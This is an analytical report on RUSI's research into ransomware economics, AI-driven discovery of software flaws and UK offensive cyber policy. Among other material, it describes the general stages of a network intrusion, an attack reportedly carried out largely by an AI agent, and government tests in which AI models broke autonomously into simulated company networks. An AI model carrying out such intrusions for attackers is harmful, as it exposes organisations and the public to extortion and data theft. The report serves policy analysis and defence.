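# Royal United Services Institute research on AI, cyber threats and UK offensive cyber policy

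## The research group, its funders and the terms it uses

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a British defence and security think tank that the Duke of Wellington founded in 1831. It is a registered charity with headquarters on Whitehall, among the ministries it hopes to influence. According to RUSI's *Our Purpose*, it now has offices in London, Brussels and Nairobi. According to its *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025), it had 118 staff at the end of March 2025, including 66 researchers, and an income of £16.6 million for the year, about three quarters of it from research. That year it issued more than 100 publications, besides its daily commentaries, and briefed senior officials in private.

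RUSI is an old institution, but its cyber programme was new in September 2019, when the defence company BAE Systems (2019) announced a three-year collaboration with it. Today James Sullivan directs the Cyber and Tech research group, which has four areas of work, according to RUSI's *Cyber and Tech*. Cyber Strategy and Statecraft covers how governments make cyber policy and use cyber operations against one another. Cyber Threats and Resilience covers the threats from criminals and hostile states, and how their targets can cope. Disruptive Technologies covers how new technology affects national security, and a smaller programme studies cloud computing for defence.

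The group's research addresses three questions relevant to this report. The first is whether AI changes ransomware attacks, in which hackers extort victims by locking or stealing their data. The second is what AI that finds software flaws means for national defence. The third is how the National Cyber Force (NCF), which carries out offensive cyber operations for the British state, should conduct them.

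Only a few staff work on these questions. Jamie MacColl, a senior research fellow, studies ransomware and leads the group's work on offensive operations. Pia Hüsch, who wrote her doctorate on offensive cyber operations in international law, has also worked on both subjects. Gareth Mott is a co-author of the ransomware papers, Joseph Jarnecki writes with MacColl on national cyber strategy, and Louise Marie Hurel is on the offensive operations team. There is also a much larger circle of fellows, some of them former officials. Conrad Prince, the group's senior cyber adviser, was a senior intelligence official. RUSI notes that Ciaran Martin is a former chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ responsible for cyber defence.

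### How the group works

The researchers work mostly by talking to people. For the project described in RUSI's *Ransomware Harms and the Victim Experience*, they reviewed existing literature, held workshops with industry and government, and interviewed victims. They also consulted police, insurers, data breach lawyers and incident responders, the specialists victims call in to contain an attack. They wanted to know what harm ransomware does, what makes the experience better or worse for victims, and why the harm is hard to measure. The project produced two long papers. *The Scourge of Ransomware* (MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, January 2024) sets out the kinds of harm, and *‘Your data is stolen and encrypted’* (Hüsch, Mott and colleagues, 2024) examines what victims go through.

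Interviews are useful for studying a crime that many victims never report. They can reveal victims' distress, or their reasons for paying a ransom, which official counts would miss. They are much less reliable for estimating frequency, because victims who agree to talk to a think tank are unlikely to be typical.

The group also holds events, and contacts with officials there feed back into its research. At one event on ransomware, MacColl spoke alongside the NCSC's deputy director for incident management and a National Crime Agency officer, as RUSI's *Recording* of the discussion shows.

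The group does not test AI models. It takes its facts about what they can do from AI companies, government testers and academics. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (Aybars Tuncdogan, 2026) relies on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and on a Stanford study. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (George Balston, 2026) draws on reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Balston also read the public documentation of five companies that host AI models and found that none described a compulsory safety filter on all inputs and outputs. A RUSI article's claims about AI capability are therefore only as reliable and current as the tests it cites, but the group often has its own evidence on victims, criminals and government policy.

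### Whose view a RUSI publication gives

RUSI's *Funding* states that the institute "adopts no corporate view" and that opinions belong to the researchers and associates who hold them, so no publication gives the view of RUSI itself. Even so, RUSI's name adds authority to everything it publishes, although the amount of work behind each piece varies a good deal.

Staff research papers have the most research behind them. They include the two ransomware papers and *Rebooting the UK's cyber strategy*, in which MacColl and Jarnecki (2026) used expert interviews to propose six priorities for the government's next cyber plan. Readers can at least ask whom the researchers spoke to and whether the conclusions follow.

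RUSI also publishes commentaries, which its *Commentary Contributor Guidelines* limit to 1,500 words. Each should be tied to a current event and "opinionated, advancing a distinct and clear idea". The author pitches the idea to an editor, and at least two people see the text before publication. The guidelines don't mention outside review. Staff and fellows write many of the pieces, and RUSI labels some of those by outsiders "Guest Commentary". Tuncdogan, whose article carries that label, keeps the copyright. Staff and guest pieces end with the same disclaimer that the views are the author's and do not represent those of RUSI or any other institution, so it would be inaccurate for a newspaper to report either as "RUSI warns".

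The UK Cyber Effects Network, which RUSI runs with NCF money, also produces essays and books. Early-career professionals on its fellowship scheme write short opinion essays for RUSI's *Cyber Effects Perspectives* series, which carries a notice that the essays represent the views of neither RUSI nor the NCF. The network's first book, *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), collects chapters by academics and practitioners, including a serving Royal Air Force officer and an NCF official identified only as "DW". According to the book's disclaimer, chapters by government employees "do not represent official government policy". That is probably true in the narrow sense, but a chapter about the NCF's principles by an NCF official, in a book the NCF paid for, suggests what people inside the organisation are willing to discuss. Because the official gives only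 initials, outsiders cannot judge their seniority or experience.

### Who pays

RUSI receives no core government funding, meaning a standing grant for its running costs, but governments do pay for particular pieces of work. According to the Charity Commission's register entry, *The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies*, government sources provided £1.57 million in the year to March 2024, about 8% of RUSI's total income.

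That modest share is a poor guide to how individual projects are funded. The NCSC's Sociotechnical Security Group and the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS), an academic body at the University of Bristol, funded the ransomware project. The NCSC also funds RISCS, according to RISCS's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024), so it supported the project both directly and indirectly. The Cyber Effects Network depends on the NCF.

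RUSI and the NCF launched the network on 10 September 2025 (RUSI, *UK Cyber Effects Network Launches*, 2025). In *Encouraging New Thinking on Offensive Cyber Operations*, Conrad Prince (2025) explained that it was needed because American doctrine had dominated the public debate but does not transfer easily to smaller democracies with fewer resources and different laws. He added that hard evidence about what democracies do in this field was scarce, and argued that a democracy needs the public's permission to carry out such operations, which requires an informed debate. In its first year the network held workshops, a day-long scenario exercise and a research symposium, and took on 11 fellows. RUSI (2026) announced in May that the partnership would continue. The book came out in July, and a second is due in spring 2027.

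The researchers benefit from access to officials. The commander of the National Cyber Force (NCF), Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, wrote the foreword to the book, the editors invited NCF staff to contribute, and fellows can meet senior officials. The NCF shares its thinking and makes some of its staff available, but it does not open its operational record. MacColl and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers face "an almost complete lack of primary evidence" on operations by the NCF or other British bodies. Outside authors can therefore rarely check whether a British operation worked, although they can discuss whether it should work in theory.

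RUSI states that it sets its own agenda, chooses its own topics and turns down money that would compromise its independence, with oversight from managers and trustees. Outsiders have no good way to audit these assurances. The network's publications are better evidence of independence. In the book's conclusion, Prince asks what the role of the NCF fundamentally is, a question that a public relations exercise would be unlikely to include.

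The more plausible worry is about which questions researchers are invited to study. RUSI's *Call for Abstracts* for the second book invites papers on "optimising" cyber operations for conflict, with a preference for work on "what is possible rather than what is desirable". Its questions include whether Britain's commitment to responsible conduct should hold in wartime to the same extent as in peacetime, but not whether Britain should conduct fewer of these operations, or none. The NCF also has a stake in how the debate goes. RUSI's *UK Cyber Effects Network* explains that the force recognises that it needs a "license to operate" from the public and that openness helps to earn it. None of this makes an individual chapter wrong, but the network's publications may not cover the full range of opinion on the subject.

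The conflict is milder in ransomware research because the NCSC has good reason to want to know accurately how victims are harmed. A study of victims may still reach awkward conclusions about how well the state has helped them. RUSI tells staff and associates in its *Media Interaction Guidance* (2025) not to disclose confidential information that could harm the institute or its funders. Such clauses are common, but this one matters more when the funder is an intelligence agency or a partly secret force.

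### The terms

Ransomware is a form of extortion in which attackers lock a victim's data or systems, steal the data, or both, and demand payment. People also use the word for the malicious program that locks the data or systems.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is the code that abuses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Attackers often do not need a zero-day, because releasing a fix publicly reveals the flaw, and organisations that are slow to install the update remain exposed.

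Agentic AI means AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. If a chatbot writes an exploit, a person still has to run it, work out why it failed and ask for another version, whereas an agent can do these steps itself.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, are public. Balston describes the weights as a file of numbers, typically billions of them, that is very expensive to produce and trivial to copy. After release, the developer can neither recall the model nor repair the copies. Anyone with enough computing power can run it. For one leading open-weight model released in July 2026, Balston puts the cost of the hardware at roughly £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Smaller users can instead use the model through a hosting company. With a closed model, such as the leading ones from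 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developer keeps the weights and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

The British government, in its 2022 National Cyber Strategy, defines an offensive cyber operation, or cyber effects operation, as one that adds, deletes or manipulates data on systems or networks to produce a physical, virtual or cognitive effect. Such an operation might stop a pump (a physical effect), take a server offline (virtual) or make members of a criminal gang distrust their own systems (cognitive). Prince concedes that the terminology is unsettled and that the boundary with espionage and information operations can be unclear. Read literally, the definition excludes copying a file without changing anything, which is espionage, but would include a state encrypting a company's files to frighten it into paying. States and criminals use many of the same techniques, but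 their operations differ in who authorised them, for what purpose and under what law.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions follow roughly the same sequence, whoever is behind them, because their techniques overlap. For example, the target might be a manufacturer with an office network and a factory.

The attacker first finds a target. A criminal may simply scan the internet for any organisation running equipment with a known flaw, with no particular interest in this manufacturer. A state usually starts with a named target and works out what software it uses, who its suppliers are and which employees have useful access.

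Next, the attacker has to get in. They might use an exploit against the equipment that connects staff to the office from home, trick an employee into giving up a password, or buy a stolen password from another criminal. Zero-days matter most at this stage, but an attacker with a working password doesn't need one.

The first computer an attacker reaches is seldom the one they want, so they move through the network, learning its layout, collecting more passwords and gaining administrator privileges while avoiding notice. At the manufacturer, the attacker would look for customer records, backups and any route from the office to the factory floor. A ransomware group will often copy out sensitive files at this point so that it can still threaten the victim if the backups survive.

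In the last step, the attacker causes the effect. The ransomware group encrypts the files, leaves its demand and starts bargaining over payment. A state might wipe the machines, alter data so subtly that staff think the errors are their own, or wait. Prince mentions concern that China has placed cyber capabilities on American critical infrastructure for possible destructive use later, which would mean it has taken every step except the last. Spying doesn't require the last step. Some attacks skip the whole sequence. For example, a flood of junk traffic can knock a website offline without anyone breaking in.

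AI can help at any of these points, but help at one does not get an attacker through the others. One case that Balston cites concerns getting in. In May 2026, Google described criminals preparing to attack many victims with a zero-day exploit that they had very probably developed with AI. Balston also cites Anthropic's analysis of June 2026, which found growing use of models to write malware, steal passwords and copy out data, much of which happens once the attacker is inside. Tuncdogan cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos carried out attacks of several stages on vulnerable networks.

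## Ransomware as a business, and what AI changes in it

RUSI's researchers were studying ransomware as a business before AI became a large part of the discussion. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) tested a popular explanation for ransomware's success, that insurers fund the crime by reimbursing ransoms, which gives victims little reason to refuse to pay. It draws on 12 months of interviews and workshops with experts, including cyber insurance underwriters, incident responders and ransom negotiators.

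The researchers found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay ransoms than uninsured ones. That leaves room for a modest effect, which interviews are a weak way to detect. A better test would compare payment rates among similar firms with and without insurance, but this requires claims data that the researchers describe as hard to collect. They did find that attackers who come across an insurance policy among the stolen files use it as leverage and to demand more, but they thought critics had overstated the claim that gangs deliberately seek out insured firms.

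In the study, MacColl and his co-authors favoured "ransom discipline", meaning that fewer victims pay and those who do pay less. They did not call for a ban on ransom payments, or for insurers to stop covering them. Before paying, an insured victim would have to check whether payment would breach sanctions, notify the police and show in writing that it had exhausted the alternatives. They also blamed the government's "black-and-white" position on payments for leaving victims without good advice on how to negotiate.

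### What an attack does to people

For their 2024 study of harm, MacColl and colleagues conducted 42 interviews between November 2022 and March 2023, 20 with victims from sectors including education, local government, technology and manufacturing, and 22 with professionals who deal with attacks. They also held two online workshops, one with 26 participants to gather material and one with 21 to check the themes they had identified. They caution that public bodies outnumbered private firms among the victims and that very few small businesses took part.

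The researchers sorted the harm from ransomware into three orders. First-order harm falls on the attacked organisation and its staff. Second-order harm falls on people and organisations connected to it, such as patients or customers. Third-order harm falls on a country as attacks accumulate, and includes lost faith in public services and a sense that cybercrime is normal. They add that ransomware gives a strategic advantage to the hostile states that shelter the criminals.

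A survey of costs would be most likely to miss the psychological findings. Some people lost their jobs after an attack. Others felt shame or blamed themselves, and the strain affected their families and contributed to serious health problems. But customers and the public were sometimes more forgiving than victims expected.

A victim who pays may be buying a key to unlock its systems, or a promise that the gang will delete stolen files. The study's researchers found that locked systems do more downstream harm to individuals than leaked data. They also saw no evidence that gangs were systematically using stolen personal data for fraud, because extortion paid better. This weakens the case for paying to have files deleted, though a firm with trade secrets to protect may see it differently.

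### The argument over a partial ban

In July 2025 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and transport systems. Other businesses would have to notify the government before paying. MacColl doubted that a partial ban would work, and his account of how gangs make money suggests one reason it might not. In *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, an article in The Record, a cyber news site, he said that most gangs attack many targets, expect most of them to refuse, and still make tens of millions of dollars if 20% pay.

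A gang like that can do without ransoms from British hospitals and councils, and may not even know about the ban. The ban would still keep public money from criminals, and a gang that knew about it might attack private firms instead. But a hospital with locked systems and no working backups would lose one way of regaining access, and the harm study suggests that the public suffers most in this situation.

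### Why criminals might not need AI

The group's main argument about AI and ransomware rests on the same economics. In *Beyond the Hype*, a RUSI commentary published in August 2026, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that AI improves the ransomware business without revolutionising it. Lyne has police experience, having been head of cyber intelligence at the National Crime Agency when Cybersecurity Magazine interviewed him. He and MacColl dispute security companies' marketing claims that AI will let unskilled people into the trade and produce autonomous ransomware on a scale that overwhelms defenders.

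RUSI's research starts from the view that criminals have an almost unlimited supply of victims because so many organisations defend themselves badly. If phishing emails still get a gang into company networks, it has no reason to spend time and money on something cleverer. Most gangs therefore copy what works. They change their methods to increase profit, or to restore it when better defences have reduced it.

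Lyne and MacColl support this with the history of ransomware. The attacks that made it a major threat in the late 2010s used much the same techniques as the banking malware of the previous decade, but the business around them had changed in six ways:

1. Gangs turned from individuals to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms.
2. They put people in charge of each attack, who could choose what to steal and fit the demand to the victim.
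3. They specialised, so that one criminal could buy tools or services from another.
4. Some of them organised themselves rather like companies, which let them grow.
5. They took payment in cryptocurrency, a cheap and reliable way to collect large sums.
6. They built brands, which frightened victims and also gave them some reason to trust that paying would work.

Cryptocurrency doesn't quite fit this list because it was a new technology, and it mattered a great deal because it solved the problem of getting paid. The history therefore suggests that a technology can transform ransomware if it removes whatever is limiting profits, which is a narrower lesson than "money, not technology".

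Lyne and MacColl's rule about innovation is also somewhat inconsistent. They write that criminals tend to innovate "when they have to", but also that they innovate when it increases profit. The shift from targeting individuals to targeting companies looks more like a pursuit of bigger ransoms than a response to failure. If higher profit is enough of a motive, gangs could adopt AI while their old methods still work, provided that it is cheap and helps with the part of the job that limits their income.

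AI models such as Claude Mythos can find software flaws, but Lyne and MacColl expect no significant shift in how many organisations suffer ransomware attacks, because gangs already have access to plenty of potential victims. Some commentators instead fear a "vulnpocalypse" in which criminals use those flaws to reach huge numbers of new victims.

Lyne and MacColl's main example is the Cl0p gang's 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. By exploiting one new flaw, Cl0p compromised data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. They point to indications that the gang then struggled to manage so many victims. If so, the flaw gave Cl0p far more access than it could use to collect ransoms.

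MOVEit also shows the weakness of the argument, because one flaw produced many victims even if it produced fewer ransoms than it might have. The people whose data Cl0p stole were victims whether or not it went on to extort anyone. A count that MacColl and his colleagues cited in their harm study put the total at more than 2,600 organisations and 60 million individuals. In Britain, Cl0p compromised a human resources company and probably exposed the details of staff at British Airways, Boots and the BBC. The evidence about Cl0p's difficulties is also thin, and it dates from before gangs could hand much of the work to AI.

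The other case is JADEPUFFER, an attack in which an AI agent did much of the hacking. According to ramsac's *JadePuffer and the rise of AI-driven ransomware*, researchers at the security company Sysdig called it the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reportedly exploited the initial weakness, stole credentials, reached other systems and damaged data. Lyne and MacColl reply that the attack was not fully automated, because a human still chose the target, built the infrastructure and oversaw the operation.

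Both descriptions can be accurate, since Sysdig's covers the intrusion and Lyne and MacColl's covers the whole criminal operation. But a gang's finances depend less on whether a human is involved than on how much of that person's time each attack takes. An operator who supervises ten agents is still in charge, but may do several times as much work as before.

### Testing the argument with invented numbers

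Suppose that a gang can break into 200 firms a month but has enough people to negotiate with only 20. Suppose also that one in five of those firms pays, which matches MacColl's illustration. The number of payments is then

payments = 0.2 × (firms entered or firms negotiated with, whichever is smaller)

This comes to four payments a month. Lyne and MacColl's argument implies that if AI let the gang enter 400 firms instead of 200, the gang would still negotiate with 20 and get four payments.

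If AI instead lets the gang negotiate with 100 firms, the gang gets 20 payments from the same 200 break-ins. Even if a chatbot negotiates poorly and only one firm in ten pays, the gang gets 10 payments, more than twice what it had before. Once the gang can negotiate with all 200 firms, access becomes the limit, and every extra flaw that AI finds is worth money to the gang.

Breaking into more firms can also raise a gang's income without extra negotiators, if the gang can tell which victims would pay most. Suppose one firm in 20 can pay £1 million and the rest £100,000, and that one in five of each kind again pays. From 200 break-ins, the gang can pick out 10 rich firms and fill its other 10 negotiating places with ordinary ones, for an expected £2.2 million a month. From 400, it can fill all 20 places with rich firms and expect £4 million, nearly twice as much from the same number of payments.

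The example considers one gang in isolation, so it understates how useful spare access is. Specialisation is one of Lyne and MacColl's six changes, and a gang with more access than it can use may be able to sell some of it. New gangs would also bring their own negotiators. MacColl told The Record that the business depends on "having access to enough victims", which is consistent with this, since an established gang may already have enough while a new one may not.

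So Lyne and MacColl's conclusion depends on AI being mainly a tool for breaking into systems, but criminals already use it in other ways. In November, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reported on a conference talk by Bob McArdle, director of cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI. He said some groups use chatbots for the opening stages of negotiation and AI tools to pick out the most important stolen data, the two jobs that the invented gang lacked the staff to do. McArdle also told SC Magazine UK that the DragonForce gang had advertised a service that uses AI to analyse stolen data and produce material for pressuring victims.

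Nobody has shown that such tools have raised a gang's income. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports measurable gains in speed, volume and the range of languages criminals can work in, including in negotiation and sorting data, but no leap to new tactics. SentinelLABS belongs to a company that sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise sees AI making the early stages of an attack more effective without fundamentally changing the business.

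McArdle agrees with them about the past but expects 2027 to be different. He thinks AI will make badly maintained systems so easy to break into that access will lose much of its market value, and brokers will have to sell something else, such as administrator privileges inside the network. Falling prices would fit Lyne and MacColl's claim that access is not scarce. Lower prices would also make it cheaper to start a gang, and McArdle expects more groups to appear and the large ones to take over smaller rivals.

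However, an influx of new gangs might make ransomware less profitable. Mishcon de Reya notes that small or short-lived groups have less of a reputation to protect, so victims trust them less to supply a working key or delete the data. If AI brings in many unknown gangs, more victims may decide that paying is pointless. The number of attacks could then rise while the share of victims who pay falls.

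McArdle's other prediction challenges the RUSI research more directly. He expects gangs to make more money by selling stolen data, alongside extortion, because AI can quickly turn large numbers of files into something other criminals will buy. The harm study found that such sales paid less than extortion, and MacColl told The Record that he still saw no great risk of criminals making money from personal data, since attackers prefer corporate data they can use for extortion or further break-ins. The trade is unattractive partly because the data has to be sorted by hand, and AI reduces that work. McArdle's employer sells protection against such attacks, and his forecast is untested.

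There is some evidence that established gangs are trying AI without waiting for their profits to fall. Lawfare describes FortiBleed, an AI-driven hacking campaign that harvested login details for use in data extortion, and reports links to the INC and Lynx ransomware groups. This counts somewhat against Lyne and MacColl's expectation that criminals will not widely adopt AI agents unless existing methods become much less profitable. One campaign is not widespread adoption, but it suggests that some successful criminals will try AI early. Lyne and MacColl's account is probably right about ransomware up to the summer of 2026, but it is a less reliable guide to the next two years because AI could plausibly remove the limit it relies on.

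### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

The NCSC sounds considerably more worried. In its annual review of November 2026, it judged it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malware against British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026). Possible targets include power stations, airports and hospitals. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

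That forecast is compatible with Lyne and MacColl's argument, because a single attack on one hospital would fulfil it even if the total number of ransomware victims stayed the same. The forecast is fairly safe if "AI-powered malware" covers any malicious program that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, but bolder if the malware has to use an AI model during the attack.

The two sides also agree on a good deal. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said AI had not "invented new ways to attack us". He blamed old weaknesses and years of "tech on the cheap". Lyne and MacColl similarly argue that poor defences keep criminals supplied with victims.

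Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", because attackers can now find and exploit neglected flaws on a previously unimaginable scale. Lyne and MacColl reject that reasoning for ransomware, since they do not think a shortage of flaws was holding criminals back. Both views could still turn out to be right, because Horne was speaking about cyber incidents of every kind, including those caused by states. A spy agency that wants to get into one particular ministry may need a new flaw much more than a gang that will attack any firm with money.

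The rise had not arrived when Horne spoke. Software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation, according to Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC's incident figures do not show it either. The table combines the figures in The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) with the previous year's from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025).

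| Year to the end of August | Reports to the NCSC | Incidents needing its support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, while nationally significant incidents fell by about 61%, to slightly below the 89 recorded in the year to August 2024. These figures don't show that the sceptics were right. As late as April 2026, Horne called the number of incidents "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep drop. A change in how the NCSC classifies incidents might explain part of the drop. The figures also cover much more than ransomware, and Horne said in April that most of the nationally significant threats came directly from states. A count of British ransomware victims, and of how many paid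 a ransom, would be a much better test of Lyne and MacColl's argument.

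## AI that finds software flaws, and how Britain should defend itself

Ransomware gangs may already have all the victims they need, but a state trying to get into a particular ministry or power station may need a new software flaw. National defence therefore depends partly on how quickly each side can find flaws and act on them.

### The race to fix a flaw

When a software maker releases a fix, or patch, attackers race to write an exploit before customers install the patch. If an attacker finds the flaw first, no patch exists yet, and the attacker can keep using the exploit until somebody else discovers the flaw.

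Suppose attackers take 10 days to write an exploit after a patch comes out, and a company takes 14 days to install the patch. The company is at risk for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company patches no faster, it is at risk for 13 days. To get back to four days, it would have to install patches within five days.

AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits, and it can help the software's maker write the patch. It helps much less with installing the patch, because the customer still has to check that it won't break anything and find a time to switch the system off. Customers also have more patches to install when more flaws are found.

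### The evidence from Claude Mythos

In 2025 an outside author, Tom Johansmeyer, argued in RUSI's *AI and Cyber* that exaggerated fear of AI was a bigger danger than AI itself. He compared it to decades of warnings about "cyber war" that had gone beyond the evidence, and complained that the forecasts about AI relied on words like "could" and "may". His criticism was fair at the time, but a year later more could be measured.

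Aybars Tuncdogan's May 2026 guest commentary for RUSI opens with the web browser Firefox. A preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly helped find 271 flaws in it, while earlier testing with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus, had found 22. Tuncdogan also cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. A zero-day exploit for a browser can cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million.

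The Firefox numbers are hard to compare because 14 of the 22 earlier flaws were of high severity, but nobody disclosed the severity of the 271. Many flaws also never lead to a working exploit. The 6.9 years is a historical average, and AI may shorten it. If defenders find old flaws sooner, exploits will lose their value faster, including those that governments and others have stockpiled.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. The research group combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, at three to 13 months, but even a three-month lead would be a jump.

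The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was giving selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That could still make a practical difference, since people have to check the reports.

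So Tuncdogan's Firefox figure is weaker evidence of a leap than it looks. But a company that is slow to install patches is still at risk, because faster exploit writing lengthens its 13-day gap.

### Tuncdogan's remedy

Tuncdogan expects the worst of the disruption to pass. In the 2000s people worried about Metasploit, sqlmap and Burp Suite, easy-to-use programs that automated parts of hacking. Attackers used them, but defenders also ran them against their own systems, and the programs became standard equipment. Tuncdogan thinks AI will follow the same course. The danger is greatest during the transition, when flaws are found faster than some organisations can respond. Later, both sides will have similar tools, and the advantage will go to whoever is better at what AI cannot yet do.

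This assumes that the transition ends. Metasploit improved gradually, but AI models improve so quickly that a defender who has adapted to one may have only a few months before the next.

If AI tools become part of basic defence, Britain needs access to them, and the best ones come from a few foreign companies. Tuncdogan lists prices, the companies' own policies and export controls among the things that could interrupt access. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because the US government had imposed export controls on them, Techdirt reported. Nobody can have depended much on models that new, but a similar order could cover one that British defenders had relied on for years.

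Using a foreign model also means giving it the code. If that code runs a power station or a weapon, the security, staff and future owners of the company behind the model would become matters of British national security. Yet Tuncdogan thinks Britain cannot afford to build everything itself. He would use the best commercial models for ordinary work and keep "sovereign" tools, controlled by Britain and built on open-source software, for secrets. A British platform could route each task to a suitable model.

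Suppose a council submits the code for its parking-permit website. The platform labels the code as ordinary and sends it to the best commercial model, which returns a list of possible flaws. An engineer checks the list, and the council fixes the real flaws. The platform can also run the code through the sovereign model and record which flaws that model misses. Sanitised results would go to bodies such as the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so that the government knows where to spend money.

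The radar code never leaves hardware that Britain controls. The platform sends it to a local model, logs who had access and returns the results to engineers with security clearance. If a foreign company cuts off its service, the council's code can go to another company or to the local model.

Much depends on how systems are labelled, because the permit website may share a login system with something much more sensitive. A company that scans hundreds of ordinary systems could also work out how British government networks fit together. Tuncdogan would address this by dividing the work so that no outside company sees everything. The platform would also hold a list of unfixed flaws in British systems, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

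A more basic problem is that the weaker model checks the radar code. A foreign intelligence service with the stolen code and a better model may find flaws that the British tool missed. The government can't measure this directly by comparing the models, because only code that is safe to show a foreign company can go through both. It would therefore learn most about how its tool performs on less sensitive software, such as the parking permit system. Engineers could reduce the problem by separating out any public software libraries in the radar code and sending those to the best model, but the weaker model would still check the secret part.

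### Whether AI favours the attacker

Tuncdogan believes that rapid adoption by defenders can reduce most of the short-term risks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* likewise described the institute's work with the NCSC on how organisations could keep an advantage over attackers. But in September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot use AI agents as freely as attackers.

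*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out Chismon's reasoning. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt may have no consequences. A defender's agent often has no such signal. It also acts on the live systems it is meant to protect, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption the defender was trying to prevent. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

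This is a good argument about agents that change live systems, but it applies much less to the work Tuncdogan mostly has in mind, because a model that reads source code and reports flaws can't take down a hospital. Chismon himself recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging riskier ones partly by how far their effects would reach and whether anyone could reverse them. He and Tuncdogan disagree more about timing. Chismon says organisations cannot wait for agentic defence and should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

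Martin reported that, by September, the surge in patches had brought no matching rise in attacks. This could mean that defenders were ahead, that attackers were slow to adopt the tools, or that some break-ins had not yet been noticed. By November, Martin could report that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, though each patch protects only the machines on which it is installed.

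On 1 December, AISI published test results that surprised its staff. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute then built harder tests, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. It simulates the better-defended network of a fictional company with valuable research to steal, and AISI did not plant a way in.

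OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both successful models had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model qualifies if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

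These results count against Tuncdogan's comparison with the 2000s. Metasploit needed a human operator, but the models in this test formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. If they can do this against a reasonably secure network, human skill may not separate attackers from defenders for as long as he expects.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. The agency did not claim that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration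 mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The NCSC thought that real attacks of this kind would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

The NCSC also asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, which is hard to reconcile with Chismon's warning that a hasty patch can cause the same damage as an attacker. The best way to avoid this problem is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, as the NCSC also advises.

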